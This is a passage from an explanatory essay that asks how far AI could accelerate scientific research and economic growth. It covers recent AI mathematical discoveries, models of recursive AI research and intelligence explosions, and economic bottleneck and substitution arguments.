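These reasons are suggestive but not conclusive. Scientists who make one famous discovery get more funding and better students, which helps them make another. CRISPR looks like an obvious opportunity only in hindsight, because biologists in the 1980s knew thousands of other odd facts about bacteria, most of which have led to nothing important.

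Amodei's estimate also assumes millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each running at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people who never slept. If all this speeds up biology only tenfold, returns diminish steeply. Amodei agrees, and for the same reason he expects self-improving AI to have a smaller effect than many people imagine. Some critics think he accepts this limit too readily, because an AI this capable might also build robots or tools that speed up the experiments.

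### Fewer rounds of experiments

Suppose that a project needs $n$ experiments in sequence. Each takes $w$ years to run, and the scientists need $d$ years to plan it and make sense of the results. If they could think $s$ times faster, the project would take

$$T = n\left(w + \frac{d}{s}\right) \text{ years}$$

A project with ten experiments, each requiring a year and a half of thinking and half a year to run, takes 20 years at human speed. Thinking a hundred times faster reduces this to about five years, and thinking even faster would hardly help, because the experiments alone take five years. But if better planning reduces the number of experiments needed to four, the project takes about two years. So intelligence can reduce the time spent waiting for experiments as well as the time spent thinking.

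A simple puzzle shows how much a clever design can reduce the number of tests an experiment needs. Exactly one of 1,000 samples contains a toxin, and a test can detect it even in a mixture. Testing the samples separately could take 999 tests. Instead, a scientist can number the samples from 0 to 999, write each number as ten binary digits, and make ten mixtures. The first contains a drop of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second a drop of every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. She tests all ten at once. A mixture tests positive only if the toxic sample has a 1 in that place, so the ten results give the digits of its number. No design can guarantee an answer with nine tests, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

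Better drugs would make trials shorter too. Amodei points out that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need a lot of patients to detect any effect. As a rule, a drug with twice the effect needs only a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two might have been enough. He is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, because many projects can run at once. But he doubts that anyone could make a hundred years of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to succeed the first time.

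### Simulations and old data

Scientists can also replace some experiments with simulations. Kelly replies that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and that checking it against the real thing takes as long as ever. Both points are true, but what a simulation leaves out often makes no difference. Astronomers can predict eclipses without knowing anything about the rocks inside the Moon. And once people have checked a simulation, they can use it many times. Car makers can simulate thousands of crashes for each car they destroy. Simulations help much less where nobody knows which details matter, as with a new drug in a human body.

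Finally, scientists could learn more from data they already have. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while others reported poor blood flow in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which makes fingers cold and numb. Hardly anyone had read both sets of papers. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later gave his idea some support. An AI that had read everything might find many connections like this, but scientists would still have to test them in trials, and most of the plausible ones would probably turn out to be wrong.

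These replies weaken Kelly's objection without removing it. Biologists may need far fewer experiments than they run now, but they will still need some, and those will take time.

### A counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture

Mathematics rarely requires laboratory experiments, so it is a good place to test whether better thinking alone leads to discoveries. AI made several mathematical discoveries in 2026. According to NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026), OpenAI announced in May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. The disproof of the Jacobian Conjecture followed in July.

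The Jacobian Conjecture is about polynomials, formulas such as $2x - 3x^2y$ that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Three polynomials in $x$, $y$ and $z$ turn each point of three-dimensional space into another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much they stretch or squash the space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, other polynomials will move every point back to where it started. With one variable, a polynomial with the same nonzero slope everywhere is a straight line, and another straight line undoes it.

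To disprove the conjecture, somebody had to find polynomials with a constant, nonzero determinant that send two different points to the same place, leaving no way to tell which point to go back to. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* reports that several mathematicians, including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, believed they had proved the conjecture, but each proof contained a subtle error.

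On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. With $u$ as shorthand for $1 + xy$, its three polynomials are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_1 &= u\left(u^2 z + (1 + 3u)\,y^2\right) \\
f_2 &= y + 3x\left(u^2 z + (1 + 3u)\,y^2\right) \\
f_3 &= x\left(2 - 3xy - x^2 z\right)
\end{aligned}
$$

*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) explains that the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but three different points, $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$, all map to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. Anyone can check this by hand. For example, at $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ the third coordinate is $f_3 = 2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0$.

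This result is not in serious doubt. NDTV reports that Tao and the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman confirmed it. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) worked out further examples and verified them in exact arithmetic. The conjecture therefore fails with three or more variables, but the two-variable case is still open.

### What the counterexample is evidence for

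Some mathematicians weren't impressed. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes Andrew Blumberg, saying that the counterexample shows little except that there are a lot of polynomials, which machines can check more easily than people can. But no machine could have checked them all. Three polynomials of this size have up to 360 coefficients, and even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about $10^{172}$ combinations. The model must somehow have narrowed the search enormously.

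Finding the counterexample may not have required ideas beyond human reach, though. Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the problem since 1985, wanted to understand how someone could have found it without AI. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) shows that very elementary mathematics is enough. This is easier to see once one knows that a counterexample exists, but it suggests that people missed this one partly because they were looking elsewhere, perhaps for a proof. If a famous problem had an elementary answer that went unfound for 87 years, there are probably many more such answers to find, at least in mathematics.

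Other people built on the discovery quickly. Gao reports that somebody found an infinite family of counterexamples within a day, and that a geometric explanation followed three days later. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) describes how its human author told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro that the Jacobian Conjecture was false and asked whether a related conjecture might also have a small counterexample. The model produced one with four variables. After seeing it, Claude Fable 5 found one with three. This is what we would expect if the fourth premise is true, although so far the discoveries have mostly led to more mathematics.

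AI also helped with the explanations. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line whose complement is* (2026) credits an AI-assisted comment, posted the day after Alpöge's announcement, with a geometric way to understand his example, then derives a more general criterion that explains why the example works. So in this case, people came to understand a result they had failed to find, as Deutsch would expect.

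### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published a much larger set of results from a model it hadn't released. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and selected 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. In September OpenAI had announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

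Mathematicians had confirmed much less of this by the time of these reports. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publishing them because a sign error in one affected the other two. It also revised 14 more. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) says that OpenAI had translated about 42% of the main results into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. A proof that passes is very unlikely to contain a logical error, but people have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, that the result is new, and that it matters. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about how to publish the results. International Business Times reports that the panel had not endorsed the results.

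Claims that a result is new need particular care because OpenAI's staff had been wrong about this before. In October 2025 a manager at the company claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found solutions that other people had already published. The owner of the website that listed the problems as open meant only that they didn't know of a solution.

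The later results are much better evidence of original work, since OpenAI has published so many full proofs. Even if only a tenth of the 372 groups were correct, new and interesting, that would be 37 contributions from a single evaluation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the results came from one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time. The results on the Riemann zeta function and the Hodge Conjecture, two of the most famous subjects in the collection, were exceptions.

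### Why mathematics came first

Almost none of the limits on Amodei's list apply to mathematics. A mathematician needs no cells, colliders or patients, and can check a proof from what is on the page. If each of OpenAI's 4,000 problems had taken three hours, a company with enough computers could have tried them all in one afternoon. A medical researcher with 4,000 promising drugs would need years to test them, and couldn't recruit enough patients to test them all at once.

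Easy checking also helps with reinforcement learning, because a computer can identify correct proofs and reward them. Failed attempts do little harm, so mathematicians can accept a much lower success rate than surgeons can. OpenAI's model produced about nine publishable groups of results for every hundred problems, which is a very good rate for open problems.

The results in mathematics are therefore strong evidence against the idea that human thinkers have little room for improvement, but weak evidence against Kelly's argument, because he was writing about experimental science. Even a correct solution to the Navier–Stokes problem wouldn't give forecasters better measurements of the atmosphere.

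### Patterns too complicated for people

Smith thinks AI could transform science even if it never becomes much better than people at the kind of science they do now. His "cloud laws" are patterns that only machines can use. If they are common in nature, engineers might be able to control things that nobody understands.

Suppose that 1,000 independent factors each explain 0.1% of the variation in some outcome. A person who follows seven of them can explain only 0.7% of the variation and will probably conclude that the outcome is random. A machine that follows all 1,000 could predict it perfectly.

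In his essay for Asia Times, Smith cites manufacturing as a field where AI could use knowledge that nobody can write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith says nobody, even at Zeiss, knows exactly how the company does this, because the method consists of countless small tricks and each employee knows only some. Other manufacturers could put sensors in their factories and record what their workers do. An AI could then suggest small changes, see which ones helped, and try again. Smith argues that this depends less on great intelligence than on a computer's ability to handle huge amounts of data quickly.

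The conjecture is plausible, since language models and AlphaFold already use patterns that nobody can state in full. But those systems had a lot of data to learn from. A researcher needs about 8,000 independent observations to have a good chance of detecting a single factor that explains 0.1% of the variation. A factory may be able to collect that many in a day, but economists have only about a dozen American recessions to study since the Second World War.

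## Whether research gets harder faster than researchers improve

As researchers make the easy discoveries, the remaining ones usually take more work, and this alone would slow research down. But AI research can also produce better researchers. Suppose a new method lets AI systems do twice as much work on the same computers. If those systems do research, they can put twice as much work into the next discovery. Progress then speeds up or slows down depending on whether the amount of work they can do grows faster than the amount each new discovery requires.

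### A model of research

Economists often use a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let $A$ be the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI software, and let $E$ be research effort, such as the number of researchers. Technology improves at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta \, A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

where $\delta$ is a constant. The return to added effort is $\lambda$. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, but it is usually lower because researchers duplicate each other's work. The other exponent, $\beta$, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate of technology:

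$$g = \delta \, \frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

If effort stays the same, growth slows, and each doubling of technology takes $2^{\beta}$ times as long as the last. To keep growth steady, $E^{\lambda}$ has to rise as fast as $A^{\beta}$. Each doubling of effort then brings $r = \lambda/\beta$ doublings of technology, where $r$ is the returns ratio.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so that effort grows in step with technology. Putting $A$ in place of $E$ gives

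$$g = \delta \, A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

Growth speeds up if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, which means that $r$ is above 1, and slows down if $r$ is below 1. The table shows a case of each, assuming that the first doubling takes a year:

| | $\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ ($r = 2$) | $\lambda = 0.5$, $\beta = 1$ ($r = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.71 times | 1.41 times |
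| Fifth doubling | 3 months | 4 years |
| Tenth doubling | 16 days | 23 years |
| All ten doublings | 3.3 years | 75 years |

Ideas get harder to find in both columns, since $\beta$ is above zero. So research can have diminishing returns at every step and still speed up.

The model counts only how much research the AI systems do. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that the model therefore describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. Ord treats the model as something like a lower bound, because developers could also use the research to make each system more intelligent.

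### Ideas are getting harder to find

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The number of transistors that fit on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as it did at the start. Progress per researcher had halved about every ten years. They found similar declines in farming and medicine, and across the American economy, progress per researcher halved about every 13 years.

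Over the same 43 years, the density of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times, which makes $r$ roughly 5. If transistors had been able to do the research themselves, these figures would have implied rapid acceleration. But chip makers also spent far more on factories over the period, which may explain some of the gains, so the true ratio could be lower. For the American economy as a whole, the same kind of calculation gives a ratio of only about a third. Falling research productivity, which people often cite against the idea that AI research could speed itself up, therefore shows that $\beta$ is above zero, but not whether it is above $\lambda$.

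### Good's intelligence explosion and its critics

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument about machine self-improvement in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow.

Good's argument also needs a premise about how much better each new machine would be. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that diminishing returns or a scarce input could prevent an intelligence explosion even if machines did all the research.

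*The Singularity May Never Be Near*, by the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), gives a simple example of how this could happen, in which each gain in an AI's intelligence is half the size of the last. If the first gain is half of the AI's starting intelligence, the next is a quarter and the one after that an eighth, so the AI can improve forever without doubling its starting intelligence.

The example shows that endless improvement can have a limit, but whether there is a limit, and how high it is, depends on how fast the gains shrink. If each gain is 99% of the last, the total approaches 100 times the first gain. If the second gain is half the first, the third is a third of the first, and so on, the total has no limit, although after 1,000 rounds it is only about 7.5 times the first gain. Walsh gives no evidence for assuming that each gain is half the last.

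He also argues that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's own ability to learn. In 2016 he pointed out that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech and images, but people had made every improvement to them. This evidence is now out of date. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

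The philosopher David Chalmers supplied Good's missing premise in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His proportionality thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% improvement in the designer always makes the next design at least 10% better than the last, the gains never shrink. Chalmers recognised that diminishing returns could make the thesis false, as they do in Walsh's example.

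The thesis is hard to test because nobody can say what 10% more intelligence is. It also combines two questions that are separate in the research model: how much more research a better mind does, and how much harder the next improvement is to find. The model measures both in units such as the number of researchers and the computing power needed for a task, but only by leaving intelligence itself unmeasured.

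In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky looks for evidence about these returns in human evolution. He notes that natural selection doesn't get better at designing brains over time, yet the brains of human ancestors kept growing for a couple of million years. He infers that better brains can't have become sharply harder to produce or less useful over that range. If so, a designer that improved along with its designs should keep speeding up. But brains could have kept growing because language and tools made intelligence more valuable, or because cooking made large brains easier to feed. In that case, each improvement could have been harder to find than the last, and selection would still have favoured it.

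The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that such a dramatic claim needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have offered. He cites the findings of Bloom and colleagues, and points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains at tasks such as chess. Neither fact settles the matter, because the chip figures are compatible with a ratio far above 1, and linear growth in chess ratings is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof is stronger, because estimates of $r$ for AI are few and uncertain.

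### How an explosion could end early

In the example with $r = 2$, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 3.4 years. Ord says the model would stop describing reality before technology became infinite, and he asks what would make it fail.

An AI must be built before it can help design its successor. Ord calls the time for one round of improvement the generation time. He proves that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time falls towards zero, however large the gain from each round. The generation time probably can't fall that far, since Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more.

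Suppose each round brings one doubling and no round can take less than a month. In the example, the first eight doublings would take about 3.2 years. After that, growth would stop speeding up, and technology would double every month, or grow about 4,000-fold a year. Ord thinks something like this is quite plausible, with a later slowdown as AI approaches the limits of chips, algorithms or training data.

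Progress can also stall if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose that training a model involves two steps that each use half of the computing power. If AI makes one step a thousand times more efficient but can't improve the other, training becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, which is true of speeding up existing software but less so of designing a new kind of network.

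Even a measure that did become infinite might mean less than it seemed to. Ord points out that a system's horizon length would be infinite if it never made a mistake on a certain kind of task. The system could still be poor at other tasks.

### Estimates for AI research

Researchers estimate $r$ for AI by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency here means how little computing power a program needs to reach a given level of performance. Ege Erdil and colleagues made an estimate for chess programs in 2024, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made estimates for other fields in 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects them:

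| Field | Central estimate of $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes people from OpenAI and Anthropic, work out what would happen if $r$ stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 once AI did all AI research. If nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

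Those are large assumptions. Two of the three ranges include 1, and all three estimates come from periods when people did nearly all the research. The researchers also had increasing computing power for their experiments. If some of the progress came from that computing power, dividing progress by growth in staff alone overestimates $r$.

### Two ratios instead of one

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, thinks a single ratio is not enough. He finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The usual model implies that some number would, because it assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In a paper dated 27 October 2026, Tadepalli instead divides AI progress into two parts. "Capability" is the share of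 research tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" is how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

Research speeds itself up only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything up. In Tadepalli's model, the most that unlimited AI labour could do is multiply the output of the human researchers by

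$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks that AI can do and $\sigma$ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. With his value of 0.61 for $\sigma$, the maximum is about sixfold when AI can do half the tasks and about 370-fold when it can do 90%. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

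There are two returns ratios, and the lower one determines whether progress speeds up in the long run. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that each year software has become about 2.5 times as efficient and the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. Efficiency has therefore doubled 1.07 times for each doubling of staff.

To estimate the capability ratio, he uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research that only people could do before. He derives this figure from the lengths of METR's tasks, but only 15 of the tasks he uses are longer than his chosen threshold of four hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour would have given about 30%.

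He then ran 200,000 simulations, each with different plausible values for these inputs:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency ratio | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability ratio | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of the simulations. The efficiency ratio was the lower one in 80% of them, and its central estimate is so close to 1 that a modest error could change the result. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The figure mainly reflects uncertainty about efficiency.

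His four sources put the growth of efficiency at 9% to more than 200% a year. He gives half the weight to the fastest estimate because it measures the cost of running models, which determines how many AI researchers a company can afford. But that estimate comes from a small set of models over a short period. Giving all four sources equal weight would lower the central efficiency ratio from 1.07 to 0.92, and progress would slow. Counting computing power for experiments as part of research effort would lower it to 0.80.

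Tadepalli also leaves out some things that could speed up progress. In his model, people always do some of the tasks, and an AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as a more efficient AI. The model is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if AI took over research completely.

### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. By their estimate, progress would keep speeding up without more staff or computing power if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since companies began using coding agents, each point has made it about 9% more productive. So the feedback is about 60% as strong as it would need to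 be, though Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger.

This doesn't contradict Tadepalli's result, because he estimates where the feedback would end up if past trends continued and AI took over more and more tasks. Both calculations are rough. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and one of his co-authors call their paper's calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

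The 9% comes partly from engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, and such reports can be badly wrong. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still find it hard to judge how much time the tools save them.

AI companies publish more direct figures, though these too are self-reported. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. To calculate these shares, Anthropic sorted its work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. The company says it used its own models to make the ratings, and outsiders can't check them because it hasn't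 published the scores for individual tasks.

Even if the 26% is accurate, it is weak evidence about the pace of progress. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real speed-up could be larger, because AI also helps with tasks that people still lead. It could also be smaller, if checking the AI's work takes up much of the time saved.

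AI wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. Writing code is only one part of research, so having AI write four fifths of the code doesn't make research five times faster. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, handing work to AI is speeding up the company's research, but no AI system can yet design and develop its successor entirely by itself.

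With more detailed data from the companies, the estimates would rely less on guesses. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of the companies' research spending goes to running AI systems that do research, or on how fast that amount is growing. Measuring research effort requires both numbers, because a company that doubles its human staff in a year may have increased its AI workforce a hundredfold.

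## How other scarce inputs limit the effect on the economy

Even if AI research speeds itself up, the economy may not speed up with it, because producing things takes more than thinking. A hospital needs nurses and beds as well as diagnoses. If these other inputs grow slowly, a large gain in capability can have a small effect on output, even if intelligence has no ceiling. Amodei makes this point about biology, and economists have tried to estimate how much it matters for the rest of the economy.

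### The part that stays slow

Suppose a company needs 100 days to release a new product, and AI can do 90 days' worth of that work ten times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 9 and the other 10 don't change, so the company finishes in 19 days, about 5.3 times as fast as before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the company would still need 10 days, so it could never become more than ten times as fast.

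Once AI has sped up the rest, the company also has a much stronger reason to shorten the slow part. Halving it would have saved 5% of the original 100 days, but it now saves 26% of the 19. Some delays will still be hard to shorten. One reader of Noahpinion pointed out that concrete takes time to cure, however good the software is.

Economists call a step that holds back the whole a weak link. In *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity*, Hidalgo and Stojkoski trace the idea to William Shockley's 1957 paper on researchers' productivity and Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model. Kremer's model is named after the faulty seal that helped destroy the space shuttle Challenger.

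When output depends on many abilities at once, returns can also be steep. Suppose a researcher's output is the product of eight abilities. Someone who is 50% better at one of them produces 50% more, but someone who is 50% better at all eight produces almost 26 times as much. An AI that is brilliant at seven and has none of the eighth produces nothing. So the AI could seem nearly useless until it gains the eighth ability, and extremely valuable afterwards.

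### How easily one input can replace another

The company in the example needs the same steps for every product, but in a whole economy people can switch to whatever has become cheaper. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how much they do so. If the price of one input halves relative to another, people use $2^{\sigma}$ times as much of it relative to the other. With an elasticity of 0.3, they use only 23% more, so they spend less on it. With an elasticity of 1, they use twice as much and spend the same.

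Now suppose that an input which accounts for a share $s$ of all spending becomes free and unlimited, while everything else stays the same. If $\sigma$ is below 1, output rises to

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

times its present level and then stops. If $\sigma$ is 1 or more, there is no limit.

| Elasticity | 2% of spending becomes free | One third becomes free | 90% becomes free |
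|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.19 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 10 times |
| 0.6 | 1.03 times | 1.8 times | 32 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 1,000 times |

The example of the 100 days corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, which is why freeing 90% gives a factor of ten there too.

The formula comes from *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary paper by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026). They apply it to software, which makes up about 2% of the American economy. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. They also calculate that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all the work people do, which accounts for about a third of the economy, output would rise by just under a fifth.

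These results depend heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured for AI. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because those studies also capture firms handing whole tasks over to machines. They also note that computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even though computing power grew enormously, as one would expect if the elasticity is below 1.

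This is reasonable evidence about past technology. But people can find new ways around a bottleneck if they have enough time and incentive. A restaurant that can't hire waiters can have its customers order at the counter. If the elasticity were 0.6 instead of 0.3, automating the same third of the economy would raise output by 84% instead of 19%, so even a modest error in the elasticity makes a large difference.

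### Growth while some tasks still need people

In reality, machines take over tasks gradually, so Jones and Tonetti also estimate how fast this has happened in the United States since 1950 and project it forwards. Across the industries they studied, they find that machines improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If businesses had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, even if their existing machines had kept improving.

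Jones and Tonetti measured automation by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each was automated in different years. They call this measurement "heroic". If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT's estimates imply, their minimum estimate of the machines' lead in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

They then consider two futures in which automation speeds up research as well as production. If machines keep improving as they have in American business as a whole, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless there are essential tasks that only people can ever do. Nobody expects infinite incomes,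 so the model must fail before then, but it does imply very fast growth.

Long-run growth depends heavily on whether machines can do the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti compare a world where people must always do 3% of tasks with one where machines eventually do everything. In their slower scenario, the two worlds are indistinguishable for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines can do everything. If people must still do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at their work. Jones and Tonetti chose the 0.5% partly by introspection.

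Their examples of work that people may keep doing for decades include running a kindergarten, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. A good enough robot could presumably rewire a building. But parents might want a person to run the kindergarten even if a robot could do it, and then no improvement in machines would remove the bottleneck.

### What happens if machines can do everything

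*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, reports that standard models of growth generally predict an explosion once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. At present, additional machines add less and less to output because there are hardly any more people to work with them. If machines could do every task, including building more machines, twice as many machines would produce twice as much. The stock of machines would then grow each year by

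$$g = iB - d$$

where $i$ is the share of output that people reinvest, $B$ is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines, and $d$ is the share of machines that wears out.

Jones and Tonetti assume that people reinvest 20% of output, that 5% of machines wear out each year, and that the economy starts with machines worth two and a half years of output. Each dollar of machines therefore produces 40 cents a year, and the stock of machines grows by 3% a year. If better AI doubled what each machine could produce, that growth would rise to 11% a year, and a second doubling would raise it to 27%. A larger economy could also pay for more research, which would improve the machines further.

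So the two sides agree about more than their forecasts suggest. Even Jones and Tonetti's model produces explosive growth if machines can do everything. The two sides differ in their assumptions about how soon, if ever, machines will take over the last tasks that need people. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, and that this delays the large gains.

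Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disagrees with Jones mainly about timing. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. He says growth is 13% in 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, a figure apparently taken from a later version of their paper. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model, by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

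*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also attributes most of the disagreement to weak links. Rapid progress in AI doesn't settle it, because most of that progress has been in work that people do on a computer. AI's success at mathematics is little evidence of when a machine will be able to rewire an old building. The history of automation doesn't settle it either, because no earlier machine could learn so many kinds of task.

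### Intelligence without enough hands

The model in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) divides production into an intelligence part, which someone could do remotely, and a physical part, which changes something in the world or requires someone to be there. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, although both take a lot of thought.

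Kording and Marinescu think of intelligence as a way to use more of what physical tools can do. A skilled operator gets more out of an excavator than a beginner does, but nobody can make it dig faster than its engine allows. Once operators use every tool as well as possible, more intelligence adds nothing. They call this intelligence saturation.

In Kording and Marinescu's main case, the elasticity between the two parts is 0.6. By the formula above, if the intelligence part accounts for half of all income, unlimited intelligence could multiply output by at most 2.8. With an elasticity above 1, there would be no cap. They say nobody has directly measured this elasticity, so they borrow an estimate for workers and machines in American factories. Their cap therefore depends on a plausible assumption about the elasticity.

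The cap also applies only while the physical part stays the same size. If the number of factories, vehicles, robots and people doing the remaining physical work all doubled, the cap would double too. Growth would then continue after saturation, at a rate that depended on how fast the physical part could expand.

By their figures, the physical part expands slowly. The average price of an industrial robot fell roughly fivefold in 30 years, from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and the decline has been slowing. When they wrote, the price of having AI do a given task was halving about every six months, so it would fall fivefold in about 14 months. But the price of a robot doesn't measure what it can do. If better AI let a cheap robot do ten times as many jobs, the physical part could grow much faster than these prices suggest.

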